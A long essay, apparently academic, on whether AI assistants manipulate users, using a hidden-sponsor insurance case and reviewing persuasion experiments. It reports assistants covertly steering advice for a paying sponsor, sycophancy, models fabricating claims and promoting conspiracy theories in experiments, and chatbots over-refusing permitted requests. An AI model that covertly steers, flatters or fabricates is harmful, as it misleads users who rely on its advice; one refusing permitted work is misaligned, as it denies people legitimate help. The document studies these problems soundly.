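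Speech serves these interests mainly by giving people their only precise way to know what is in another's mind and by helping them know their own. Many thoughts stay vague until someone puts them into words and looks at them from a distance. As evidence, Shiffrin points out that prisoners in solitary confinement often lose their grip on reality. Other prisoners also have little control over their lives but don't deteriorate as much, which suggests to her that prisoners in solitary deteriorate because they lack regular two-way communication.

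The interest on her list most relevant to manipulation is in forming beliefs and intentions independently of "distortive influences". She means that outside forces separate from the reasons a person is responding to should not fully or largely script the course of that person's thinking. This comes close to describing (d). The user responds to real reasons about price and cover, but Alder's payment, which is not one of those reasons, determined where the conversation would end.

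Shiffrin, however, limits the interest to thought that is independent "in the main and over the long term". One sponsored recommendation about insurance hardly threatens that independence. An assistant that a person consulted every day for years about money, health and politics could threaten it much more, even if no single answer was objectionable. On this view, a hidden purpose is more serious the more users rely on the assistant in their thinking.

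Shiffrin also argues, following C. Edwin Baker, that market competition puts heavy pressure on what companies say, so listeners have less reason to assume that it is sincere. She thinks Baker overstates the point, since some people in business believe what they say, but that the pressure still justifies weaker protection for business and commercial speech than for speech between individuals. A sponsored assistant looks like a clear case of commercial speech. An unsponsored one is less clear, because a company makes it but its answers need not promote anything.

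Scanlon finds the theory too high-minded because people want true beliefs for many reasons. A user who asks about flood cover is trying to protect her house, with little thought of developing her mind. He also suggests that Shiffrin has given an account of freedom of thought rather than freedom of speech. That criticism matters less here than it did in a debate about free speech, because a person can object to interference with her thinking even if the interference has no bearing on anyone's right to speak.

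### Restricting speech and wronging a listener

Scanlon's 1972 principle and Strauss's persuasion principle both concern what a government may do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* describes Scanlon's theory as forbidding certain laws, and contrasts this with treating free speech as a right. Whether an influence wrongs the listener is a separate question, though people often confuse the two.

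A man who lies to a friend about where he spent the evening has wronged her, but hardly anyone wants a law against it. Conversely, a government may ban distributing a nerve gas recipe even though a willing reader who receives it has no complaint. So an argument against regulating assistants doesn't show that their deployers treat users properly, and even if the user in (d) has a complaint, it doesn't follow that the government should act on it.

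The mistake is easiest to make with responsibility. The user in (b) is an adult who could have read the policy, and her responsibility may be a good reason to keep officials from deciding what she can read. But it doesn't excuse the deployer, just as a fraudster can't defend himself by pointing out that his victim should have checked.

Baker distinguishes formal autonomy, a person's authority to make her own decisions, from substantive autonomy, her ability to live successfully by her own values. According to Baker's *Autonomy and Free Speech*, formal autonomy sets the constitutional limits on government, while substantive autonomy should guide legislators within those limits. None of the five insurance answers takes away the user's formal autonomy, but several could leave her less able to get what she wants.

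Shiffrin's thinker-based theory makes the division between government and private influence somewhat harder to defend. If the basic interest is a mind that develops freely, it is unclear why only governments should have to respect it. *Reply to Critics*, a response to commentators on the theory, considers this objection by asking why the theory would not condemn every limit on freedom of thought, whether public or private. Constitutional lawyers may have good reasons to confine their rules to the government. Morally, though, the user's interest is the same whether the distorting influence came from a ministry or an insurer.

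### A speaker that may have no rights

In ordinary disputes about free speech, the speaker claims a right to speak, but it is doubtful that an AI assistant has any such right. Étienne Brown reviews the question in *Free to Speak, Not to Listen* (Blog of the APA, 2026). Christian List argues that AI systems cannot reasonably hold moral rights in their own name because they lack consciousness. John Basl and Joseph Bowen reach a similar conclusion because they think only a being with well-being can hold moral rights and only a conscious being can have well-being. Brown adds that theories of consciousness conflict and that the dispute may not end soon.

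The company behind the assistant might claim the right instead. American courts grant corporations speech rights, and Brown thinks that training a model is at least as expressive as writing a social media platform's moderation rules. But he also questions whether either is expressive, because on the usual account conduct is expressive only if someone intends it to convey a message that an audience would recognise. It is uncertain whether users understand a model's trained refusals as messages from the company.

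This doubt is stronger for a hidden instruction, which cannot be a message to the user because she never sees it. Alder might say that the recommendation in (d) is its message, but then it would have to explain why it hid from her who was speaking.

The user, however, certainly has rights. Scanlon's 1972 argument concerned the autonomy of audiences, so it applies even if the speaker has no rights. If a government may not keep arguments from people on the ground that they might believe them, it shouldn't matter much whether a person or a program produced the arguments. Brown cites Cass Sunstein's similar view that, under American law, the government must justify restricting even a speaker without rights if listeners want to hear it.

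The thinker-based theory applies less fully to assistants. Shiffrin values speech partly because it gives people access to other minds, and if an assistant has no mind, that benefit disappears. But a user who types out a half-formed worry is still putting her thoughts into words to examine them. Cheong (2024), in *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy*, calls such exchanges "thinking out loud" and warns that an assistant can influence ideas before the user has finished forming them. Sycophancy is a particular problem because, in Shiffrin's account, people need others partly to test their beliefs, and an assistant that agrees with everything doesn't do this.

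### One right for and against regulation

If the case rests on listeners, they need a right of their own, usually taken to be a right to seek and receive information. The European Convention on Human Rights includes such a right in its article on free expression. Brown uses two imaginary laws to show how unclear the consequences of this right are.

Under the law he calls AI Safety, a government bans the sale of chatbots that fail safety benchmarks, for instance because they give detailed instructions for building weapons, generate dangerous conspiracy theories or encourage self-harm. Under Political Bias, it bans the sale of chatbots unless developers can show that the chatbots are politically unbiased and that their information on controversial issues reflects diverse viewpoints. Both laws leave users free to ask whatever they like but affect what they can learn by asking.

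Brown then turns to Rubén Marciel, who bases the right to information on two democratic interests. Each citizen has an interest in being well informed, so that she can advance her own political views competently, and in her fellow citizens being well informed, so that they don't support harmful or unjust policies. One can read these interests as a reason for the government not to interfere, on the theory that people learn most from an open market in ideas. On that reading, both laws violate the right because they withhold information that users are actively seeking. One can also read the interests as giving the government a duty to improve what citizens learn. Marciel mentions rules that require private media to present different views fairly. On this second reading, neither law violates the right, and the right might even require them.

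Brown concludes that people who oppose AI regulation on free speech grounds may find that the right they rely on calls for regulation. This is correct, but the two laws are not equally easy to defend. One of them, AI Safety, mostly regulates content. Even Scanlon's strict 1972 principle permits the part about weapons, since detailed instructions give people new means of causing harm. It would not permit the ban on conspiracy theories if the only justification were that people might believe them.

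Political Bias is largely a rule about selection, since a chatbot could state only facts and still break it by choosing facts that favour one party. Scanlon's later argument matters here because someone has to decide which issues are controversial and which viewpoints count, and a government with that power could use it to protect itself. People's interest in a good environment therefore gives them reason to worry about both biased selection and the remedy for it. A rule against concealing a paid sponsor is less exposed to this problem, because an official can apply it without deciding which opinions deserve a hearing.

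Marciel's account is also limited because its two interests concern citizens and public policy, so they don't obviously give the insurance user a right to know who sponsored her advice. Scanlon's list includes an interest in having information and opinion about private life too. A right to information that covers (b) or (d) would therefore have a better basis in something like Scanlon's list than in democracy alone.

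### Handing over the judgment of what to consider

In these theories, the listener weighs the arguments she hears and then decides. But a user who asks an assistant which insurance policy to buy also lets it choose which reasons she weighs. However carefully she evaluates the reasons it gives, she can't evaluate one it left out. For this reason, some philosophers, including Seth Lazar, have shifted their focus from the listener's judgment to the control of her attention.

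An obvious objection is that people have always selected information for one another. A newspaper editor leaves out most of the day's events, a librarian decides which books to buy, and a doctor mentions two treatments out of ten. We don't usually think that their readers and patients have lost their autonomy. Without such help, most people would make worse decisions, and anyone who did all the selecting herself would have little time left to decide.

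Under Scanlon's 1972 definition of autonomy, an autonomous person can rely on someone else's judgment if she has her own reasons for thinking that judgment is likely to be good. So the useful comparison is between people's reasons for trusting editors, librarians and doctors and their reasons for trusting assistants.

Doctors owe duties to their patients and can lose their licences for breaching them. Librarians have professional codes too. An assistant's maker may publish rules, as OpenAI does, but it writes, interprets and changes them itself. Cheong would narrow this gap by giving AI developers professional ethics rules modelled on those in medicine and law, and review boards like those that oversee research on human subjects.

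People can also compare human sources. Readers of one newspaper can look at the front page of another, and over the years they learn what their own paper tends to leave out. Only one person sees an assistant's answer, so other readers can't point out what is missing. Asking a second assistant the same question is a real safeguard, but it is weaker than it looks when companies rent the same model, because two products with different names may then leave out the same things.

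Finally, people often know the interests of those who choose what to show or tell them. A reader knows roughly where her newspaper stands, and a customer knows that the shop assistant wants a sale. When doctors have taken money from drug companies without telling patients, people have treated it as a scandal and demanded disclosure. That reaction suggests that patients delegate to doctors on the assumption that no such payment exists.

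Human advisers sometimes lack these safeguards, and assistants could acquire them, so the comparison does not show that delegating to an assistant is different in kind. It supports the view that someone else can select information for a listener without undermining her autonomy if she has some sound basis for deciding how far to trust the selection.

Under this condition, the user in (d) has a complaint regardless of what she believed about the policies. If she assumed the assistant was choosing whatever suited her best, her reason for trusting it was mistaken. If she never thought about how it was choosing, she held no false belief, but she still lacked the fact she most needed to decide how much weight to give its advice. The trickery account of manipulation has difficulty with the second case.

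A defender of the content view can reply that the buyer lost only a chance to check the advice, and that checking would have found nothing wrong with it. That loss seems small for a single purchase that turned out well. It is larger for someone who habitually relies on the assistant, because some of the advice she never thinks to check may suit her badly.

Cheong's own definition would count (d) as manipulation. It covers subtle and covert influence on a user's thoughts, decisions or beliefs without her full awareness, whether or not anyone intends it. Cheong contrasts it with Helen Norton's narrower definition, which requires covert influence for the speaker's advantage. Leaving out intention makes sense when many companies contribute to one system. But hardly anyone is fully aware of what influences them, even when talking to a friend, so the definition needs a further test of which influences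 matter. The condition on trust could supply one by counting only influences that would change how much the user relied on the assistant if she knew about them.

### When the assistant does as it is told

The philosopher Regina Rini sees obedience as a threat to autonomy. Her draft essay *A Talking Cure for Autonomy Traps* (2023) defines autonomy as the capacity to govern one's choices by reasoning and to hold oneself accountable to that reasoning, a capacity central to Immanuel Kant's ethics. Kant thought each person does this alone. Rini sides with more recent Kantians such as Stephen Darwall, who think it depends on other people, because we learn to govern ourselves by making demands on others and accepting theirs in return.

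Rini argues that chatbots imitate one side of this relationship. They appear to make choices and give reasons, but their designers build them to comply with users and avoid offending them. Someone who spends much of her day giving orders to a chatbot gets little practice in answering to anyone. Rini fears that this will gradually weaken the person's ability to control herself by reasoning. She draws on the psychologist Jean Piaget's studies of moral development in children. She proposes treating chatbots as if they were autonomous persons, although she is certain that present ones are not.

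The argument is a forecast and depends on an analogy with how children develop. Rini doesn't offer measurements of heavy chatbot users, and users may keep their habits with software separate from their habits with people, as they do with search engines. Rini also assumes that the user is in command, but a deployer's instructions often take priority over the user's.

If Rini is right, however, loyalty to the user would not fully solve the problem in (d). Long use of an assistant could leave a user worse at reasoning with people who disagree with her, even if the assistant had no sponsor, stated only truths and followed her every instruction.

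## The argument that the wrong lies in who directs attention

Scanlon's listener judges the arguments that reach her, but most never do. Lazar's *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention* (2024) is about how some get through. He writes mainly about social media and search engines, but notes that his argument doesn't depend on this focus. He thinks agents built on language models may come to control people's access to information more fully than platforms do. His theory offers developed philosophical support for the channel view, on which the wrong in manipulation lies in a person's attention structure (the arrangement that determines what she notices and considers) and in who controls it.

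### What free expression leaves open

Lazar defines communication as involving two parties, one who expresses something and one who attends to it. Theories of free expression are mostly about protecting the first. But a lie posted online harms nobody if nobody reads it, so the harm of a lie also depends on attention. Lazar also imagines two ways of arranging online communication that leave people equally free to speak but give speakers different audiences. If only freedom of expression mattered, we would have no reason to prefer one to the other.

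Free speech theorists also tend to assume that the powerful can leave speech alone, and ask when they must. A platform can't leave speech alone, because it has to show posts in some order and any order favours some of them. Lazar compares it to a central authority that chooses the language a whole community speaks and can adjust it continually. Telling that authority not to interfere would be useless, because what it needs is guidance on what the language should be for.

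Lazar keeps the right to free expression. He even thinks philosophers were too quick to abandon arguments like Scanlon's early one, which grounded the right in autonomy, and that they rejected a sound principle because it could not answer every question about communication.

### Communicative justice

When speaking is very easy, attention becomes scarce, and Lazar treats the sharing of a scarce resource among moral equals as a problem of justice. He calls what people stand to gain or lose their "communicative interests". Some matter in themselves, such as being acknowledged, having a real conversation and being treated as an equal. Others are means to goods such as knowledge, cooperation, a sense of identity and entertainment. The most important collective interest is "civic robustness", by which he means a public sphere in which people can come together to hold those with power over them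 to account.

The theory is egalitarian because it doesn't simply call for maximising these interests. It holds that speakers should have a fair opportunity to reach an audience, much as John Rawls thought people should have a fair opportunity to compete for jobs. It also holds that platforms should serve audiences as well as they can, with special concern for oppressed groups whose social position would otherwise leave them worse off.

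Lazar's argument is democratic because it holds that good results don't give anyone the right to rule. He imagines an AI that governs all public communication flawlessly, promoting everyone's interests and protecting their rights, and argues that we should still ask what authority it has. He thinks only democratic authorisation fully answers that question, but he wants to keep governments out of day-to-day decisions because he considers them the biggest threat to free communication. Whoever holds the power must also use it properly, by publishing rules in advance, applying them consistently and letting outsiders check the results. Lazar used ChatGPT as an example of failure to do so, because its models often refused requests that OpenAI's policies allowed.

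In case (d), Alder secretly instructed the assistant to recommend Alder's policy. On this theory, that was wrong even if the user formed no false belief. Alder had no right to direct the advice, even if an impartial adviser would have made the same recommendation, just as a usurper has no right to rule even if his laws are good.

However, some of Lazar's reasons for requiring democratic authority don't apply to buying insurance. He thinks users' consent cannot authorise a social media platform, partly because anyone who leaves loses touch with everyone who stays, and partly because platforms also harm people who never joined. The insurance user can easily switch to another assistant, and bad advice about flood cover mostly harms her. Her consent might be enough to authorise the assistant, but only if she knew what she was consenting to, and in (d) she does not.

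### The listener in charge

The legal scholar James Grimmelmann also focuses on the channel, but he gives authority over it to individual listeners. In *Listeners' Choices* (2019), he describes speech as a matching problem in which speakers choose listeners, listeners choose speakers, and the law often has to decide between them. He argues that American free speech law consistently honours the listeners' choices.

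Grimmelmann (2025), in *Listeners' Choices Online*, classifies companies by how they connect speakers to listeners. Broadcasters send the same speech to everyone. Delivery services, such as telephone and email, carry speech to a listener the speaker has picked. Hosts, such as YouTube, make speech available to anyone who looks for it. Selection services, which include search engines and feeds, suggest speech that a listener might want. People need these suggestions because nobody could sort through everything online unaided.

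If selection exists to serve listeners, a search engine can fail them by showing results that differ from its own judgment of what they are likely to find relevant. In *Pluralism and Listeners' Choices Online*, a comment on Grimmelmann's article, Alan Chen (2025) reports that Grimmelmann considers this dishonest or disloyal and thinks the government may then intervene. Grimmelmann would also allow a rule requiring services that only select content to treat their own and other people's evenhandedly.

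Under the loyalty test, moving Alder to first place for money in (c) is clearly disloyal if the assistant would otherwise have put Birch first, even though both descriptions are accurate. Asking a language model the same question with and without the sponsor's instruction approximates this test. But a company could also bias the model's uninstructed judgment through training. And if the model would have recommended Alder anyway, (d) is not disloyal under the test, even if the instruction is secret.

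Grimmelmann thinks the ideal rules give listeners the most effective control over the speech they receive. Lazar, by contrast, is sceptical of giving users more choice of ranking systems, because choices that suit each person can add up to a public sphere that serves people badly. This problem matters a great deal for political news, where each person's beliefs affect everyone else, but much less for home insurance.

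### Attention for sale

*The attention market* (2026), a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that markets in attention really exist and that something is morally wrong with them. It describes these markets as trading in an ability to influence people's attention and compares them, with reservations, to the labour market.

By that definition, Alder bought influence over where the user looks first in (c) and over which policy she hears the case for in (d). The comparison with labour also suggests a possible objection. A worker normally sells her own labour and receives the wage. Here the deployer sells influence over the attention of the user, who may not know of the sale or get anything for it. The objection would not apply to every sale of attention, since newspaper readers can see the advertisements and usually pay less for the paper because of them.

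*Attentional Harms and Digital Inequalities* quotes James Williams, who sees the competition for attention as "a project of the manipulation of the will", and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who said that "an agent who controls your attention controls you". Dennett's remark is too strong, because a fire alarm takes control of everyone's attention and nobody objects. It is closer to true of someone who lets one system decide most of what she considers. Schuster and Lazar worry about that kind of reliance in *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation* (2024). They grant that recommendation systems could help people focus on what matters, but argue that current designs tend to undermine people's skill in directing their own attention.

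### From feeds to assistants

A feed ranks what other people have written, while an assistant chooses the facts and states them itself, so Grimmelmann's scheme only partly applies to assistants. His evenhandedness rule compares a service's own content with other people's, but nearly everything in an assistant's answer is its own. The loyalty test applies more easily, since it only compares what the assistant recommended with what it judged best for the user.

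An assistant also often gives one answer where a feed gives a list. Lazar describes recommendation as filtering, which produces a shortlist, and ranking, which orders it. He measures how far a platform amplifies an item on a scale from zero, if it is on nobody's shortlist, to one, if it is at the top of everybody's. An assistant that recommends a single policy has a shortlist of one. If it recommends only Alder to every customer, Alder scores one and Birch scores zero, and customers can't scroll down to find Birch.

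*Unchosen Listening* (2025), from the same law review symposium as Grimmelmann's 2025 article, notes that people once mostly heard what others happened to say at work, in church or on the street corner. It says they now have far more choice over what they hear. Someone using an AI assistant fits neither description well, because she chose to ask but had little say in the answer. Unlike someone reading a feed, she can ask what was left out, but the reply comes from the same system under the same instructions.

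Lazar's concern for the public is harder to apply to assistants. He values the ability of feeds to turn many people's attention to the same thing, because people who know that others are also paying attention can act together against those in power. Private conversations with an assistant cannot do this by themselves, but they can still do harm on a large scale. Lazar imagines a thousand people who each press a button with a one-in-a-thousand chance of drowning a man in a tank. Each press is nearly harmless, but the chance that at least one of them works is about 63%. He thinks that many slight attempts at persuasion can add up in the same way online, and he holds the platform responsible for joining them together, since no single speaker did much. The deployer of a sponsored assistant is like one person pressing all thousand buttons, so a slant that seldom changes anyone's decision can be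 a serious matter when the same company repeats it in a million conversations.

### Does one author make the channel decisive?

A defender of the channel view can argue that the view is correct because assistants combine selection and speech. On a feed, the person who wrote a misleading post and the company that promoted it are usually different, and readers can find a rebuttal by someone else. In a conversation with an assistant, the same instruction can govern the facts, the wording and the replies to follow-up questions. If a rule forbids false statements, a deployer can get the sale by leaving something out. If the rule also requires the assistant to mention major exclusions, the deployer can rely on order or emphasis. On this argument, faults in the wording are only means of getting the sale, and a remedy that ignores that aim will always leave the deployer another method.

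A defender of the content view can draw the opposite conclusion. Unlike a feed, which has a ranking separate from its posts, an assistant's answer has no ranking apart from its sentences. Leaving out the flood exclusion makes the text misleading, naming Alder first suggests that Alder is better, and raising insurance during a storm suggests that the danger is pressing. If selection reaches the user only as content, then every fault of selection that affects her is also a fault of content, and "channel" would be a name for the cause of that fault.

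This is right about what the user sees, but the same text can have different causes, and the difference may still matter to her.

### Changing one thing at a time

One way to find out is to keep the text fixed and change the sponsor, then keep the sponsor fixed and change the text.

The answer in (d) recommends Alder for good reasons and mentions the exclusion. The same answer could be given with no one paying for it, with a consumer charity paying, or with Alder paying. Most people would want to know which version they had received, and would be most troubled if Alder had paid. This suggests that something other than the words matters.

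Defenders of the content view can reasonably reply that advice normally implies that the adviser thinks it suits the person who asked. That implication may be true in the first version and false in the third, in which case changing the sponsor has made the content false without changing a word. To rule this out, suppose every answer carries a notice that the assistant may have an undisclosed sponsor, so the advice no longer implies impartiality. Any complaint the user still has when she learns about Alder must then be about the channel. She probably has one, since the deployer could easily have named the sponsor, but it is weaker because the notice warned her.

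Suppose a thousand people ask which policy to buy, and 600 would be better off with Alder and 400 with Birch. An impartial assistant recommends each policy to the people it suits, while the sponsored one recommends Alder to everyone. The 400 therefore get bad advice from the sponsored assistant. The 600 get the same text from either assistant, but the sponsored one would have recommended Alder whatever their circumstances, so they were lucky that its advice was good. The channel view and the content view differ most clearly over these 600. On the channel view they still have a complaint, because an adviser owes people more than advice that happens to be good, but on the content view they were not injured.

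In the next four answers, Alder remains the sponsor and only the text changes. The first answer falsely claims flood cover, the second omits the exclusion, the third recommends Alder but mentions the exclusion, and the fourth says that Birch is better for a house like hers. If control over attention were the whole wrong, the first three would be equally bad, because in each of them Alder directs the answer towards its own sale. Yet the false claim is plainly worse than the candid recommendation. Removing the sponsor from the first answer wouldn't make it much better, since the user would still believe that she has flood cover. Someone who holds the channel view could plausibly reply that the fourth answer shows Alder had little real control, but that doesn't explain why the first is worse than the third.

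So each change makes a moral difference that the other can't account for. But the result from changing the sponsor is less secure, because people who object to a hidden sponsor may do so only because they suspect the text has a flaw they haven't noticed. By stipulation, the text in the example has no such flaw, but in ordinary life the suspicion would often be reasonable.

### Every answer has to select

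Every answer leaves things out, so choosing what to include cannot by itself be what makes manipulation wrong. Cass Sunstein defends nudges in a similar way. He thinks objecting to nudges in general is pointless because people always choose in some setting.

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, replies that a setting need not have a designer. Many old cities grew gradually as people dealt with one constraint after another, and he sees no benefit in calling the result urban planning. He also doubts that presentation always matters, because many choices stay roughly the same across a wide range of equivalent descriptions, and some researchers have argued that no evidence that nudges work remains after correcting for the tendency to publish only positive results.

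An assistant's answers are partly planned. Perhaps nobody decided that this answer should omit the rules on burst pipes, but a company built the system that omitted them and can change it. When Alder pays to influence the answer, the design is deliberate. Even Sunstein's defense of nudges excludes those with illicit ends, such as helping powerful private groups, and he requires public officials to be open about the nudges they use.

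Lazar agrees that platforms can't avoid influencing what people see, but he thinks this is why they need a standard. A short answer about insurance can include only some of the facts, but Alder's money needn't determine which ones.

### What could make selection fair

The user's stated goals are the simplest standard, and they fit Grimmelmann's emphasis on listeners' choices. But people don't state what they take for granted. If a user asks for the cheapest policy from a reliable company, an answer that omits the policy's flood exclusion may do exactly what she asked, even if she assumed floods were covered.

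Lazar rejects users' preferences as a standard for platforms. He argues that platforms caused the present problems by giving people what engages them, and that they partly create the preferences they satisfy. Much of this criticism concerns preferences that companies infer from clicks. He is more hopeful about a language model agent that asks a person what she wants to see, asks why when it gets something wrong, and perhaps runs on her own phone and works only for her. But if she has taken the agent's advice for years, that advice may have partly shaped the goals she states.

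A more demanding standard is reflective endorsement, meaning that the user would accept how the assistant selected its material if she understood the selection and had time to think. The flood exclusion belongs in the answer because she would object to its omission. Alder's payment fails this standard unless she would accept that too. In (e), the storm case, the result depends on whether she would be glad of the reminder on a calm morning. Lazar describes an agent that does something similar. When a user is about to post an angry reply, it reminds her of what she earlier said she wanted.

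Somebody has to predict what she would endorse, though, and a deployer has reason to predict whatever suits its business. Koralus has a similar fear about AI that steers people towards what others consider good for them, which he calls "autocomplete for life". He wants assistants to ask questions and encourage open-ended inquiry, as Socrates did. Asking her "Has your street ever flooded?" might well help her more than a recommendation. But choosing which question to ask is also a form of selection, and Koralus himself warns that people can be overwhelmed by the number of decisions they face.

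Viewpoint balance requires an answer to represent the main positions fairly. This makes sense for a disputed political question but not for a choice between two insurance policies when one clearly suits the user better. Balance can also conflict with the user's wishes. Chen imagines a platform called Balanced Social Media that flags doubtful posts and, after a user has read perhaps ten stories in a row from one side, shows her one from another. She cannot turn this off. The terms of service explain it, but Chen admits that this disclosure may accomplish little, citing a Deloitte survey in which 91% of people accepted terms of service without reading them. He worries that a government following Grimmelmann's approach could forbid the platform as disloyal. More generally, he fears that listeners who can shut out everything unwelcome will have "a kind of quiet heckler's veto" over anyone trying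 to change their minds.

For private decisions, reflective endorsement seems the best of these standards, because the omission in (b) is wrong by that standard, but the assistant doesn't have to give equal time to a worse policy. It works less well for politics, where each person might happily endorse a selection that kept her from hearing the other side. The case for balance is stronger there, but someone has to decide which views deserve to be included. Lazar would have democratic governments set the broad aim and stay out of particular decisions, which would leave much of that choice to the company that runs the assistant.

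## Experiments that change what the assistant says

A rule that assistants may state only truths would spare everyone from deciding which views deserve a hearing. It would remove most of assistants' power to mislead if they persuade mainly with falsehoods, but a deployer could obey it and lose little if true statements persuade about as well. Researchers have tested this by varying what an assistant says, or how it argues, and measuring how far people's opinions move.

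### Persuasion by weight of facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants rated a political opinion from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The model had instructions to argue for one of 707 positions on subjects such as healthcare and immigration. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The effect, measured as the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards, was 9.4 percentage points in the average condition.

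That comparison does not separate the effect of a persuasive purpose from the effect of what the model said. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore gave every model the same purpose and varied the strategy. Some models received only the instruction "Be as persuasive as you can", which moved opinion by 8.3 points. Others also received a particular strategy, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Instructions to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, 27% more than the basic instruction. Instructions to make moral appeals moved opinion less than the basic instruction did.

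Personalisation mattered less than many people had feared. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and her reasons for it, and trained others on details such as age and party. These methods added an average of 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5, and none added more than one point.

Post-training could increase persuasion further. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies change minds. At each turn the assistant drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one to send. With open models, which outsiders can modify, this added 2.3 points to an effect of 7.3. One small model rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it about as persuasive as a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts differed less. But OpenAI's own post-training also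 made a difference, since two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points.

The successful methods all produced many claims that someone could check. Each additional claim was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.3 points, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions. This is a correlation, because nobody assigned the models a number of claims to make, but it held across prompts, models and training methods.

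Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but when the more persuasive version of GPT-4o was told to supply facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. The reward model also lowered accuracy, by 2.2 points, although nobody had asked for falsehoods. Like the software that keeps whichever web page sells most, it rewarded what worked, and inaccurate claims came with it. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an assistant combining all the most effective methods would move opinion by 15.9 points and make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

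The evidence suggests that the false claims were not what persuaded people. In one condition, the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the analysis controlled for the total number of claims. The fabrication test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, the most likely explanation for the false claims is that a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones. If so, an accuracy rule would protect people from false beliefs about the details of a policy, but it might do little to stop an assistant from changing their minds about the policy itself.

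### Assistants against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI assistants with people who persuade competitively or professionally. Their four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a program. In three of the experiments, the topic was one of ten positions on British policy, and the control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

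The researchers gave the human side considerable help. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten positions, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows the humans' effects on opinion and the AI's lead over them, in percentage points.

| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion | AI's lead |
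|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary Prolific workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Afterwards they made more claims but were not measurably more persuasive.

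Limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies eliminated its lead over the coached debaters. The debaters had averaged 54 words per reply and taken about a minute and a half to write each one, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Length and speed changed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

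It is unclear why making more claims would make an assistant more persuasive, and the answer affects whether the practice is manipulative. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possibilities. Each claim may add a little weight, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person, or people may treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. People are responding to the arguments themselves in the first two cases, but to the number of claims in the third. An assistant that added claims to exploit that habit would come close to manipulation on several of the philosophical accounts, even if every claim were true.

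Participants were also poor judges of accuracy. Whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (the correlation was 0.05). This is a problem for any theory that leaves listeners to weigh claims themselves. Scanlon's autonomous listener checks what she hears against other evidence, but nobody can check 37 claims during a conversation of about 14 minutes. Someone else would have to check them, which is a good argument for an accuracy rule.

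The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence. When the researchers offered participants a new bonus some months later, neither kind of conversation still had a detectable effect on giving. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had also shrunk, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

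### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are a better test of whether truth has an advantage than political positions, which are seldom simply true or false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and to rate from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. Each then talked with a model instructed to argue either for or against the theory. Fact-checking software classified 91% of the theories as false.

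The first of the four studies used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, and the second used the ordinary version. In both, the researchers allowed the model to invent evidence. In the third, they told the ordinary version to use only accurate claims. The fourth compared newer models from four companies, which were also allowed to invent evidence. The table shows the average change in belief, in points, and the share of the model's claims in favour of the theory that were false.

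| Model | Change when arguing for | Change when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

In the first two studies, the models promoted conspiracy theories about as effectively as they refuted them. GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made no difference, since it tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. Participants thought the model arguing for the theory had made stronger arguments and given them more new information, and they didn't find it more biased. Truth had some advantage in producing large changes in belief, since in the first study arguments against a theory moved 16% of people by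 40 points or more, while arguments for one moved only 7% that far.

The accuracy instruction cut the effect of arguing for a theory by roughly two thirds and left the effect of arguing against one almost unchanged. Part of the reduction came from the about 15% of conversations in which the model failed to promote the theory as instructed, often because it started laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing the other side. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points in those conversations. But even when the model did argue for the theory, it had only 64% of the effect that ordinary GPT-4o had without the instruction.

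Costello and colleagues did not preregister this third study separately, and they call its results exploratory. They also recruited the compared groups separately, so differences between the groups could have contributed to the drop, although those differences alone are unlikely to explain one this large. The new instruction also changed two things at once, withdrawing permission to invent evidence and requiring accuracy.

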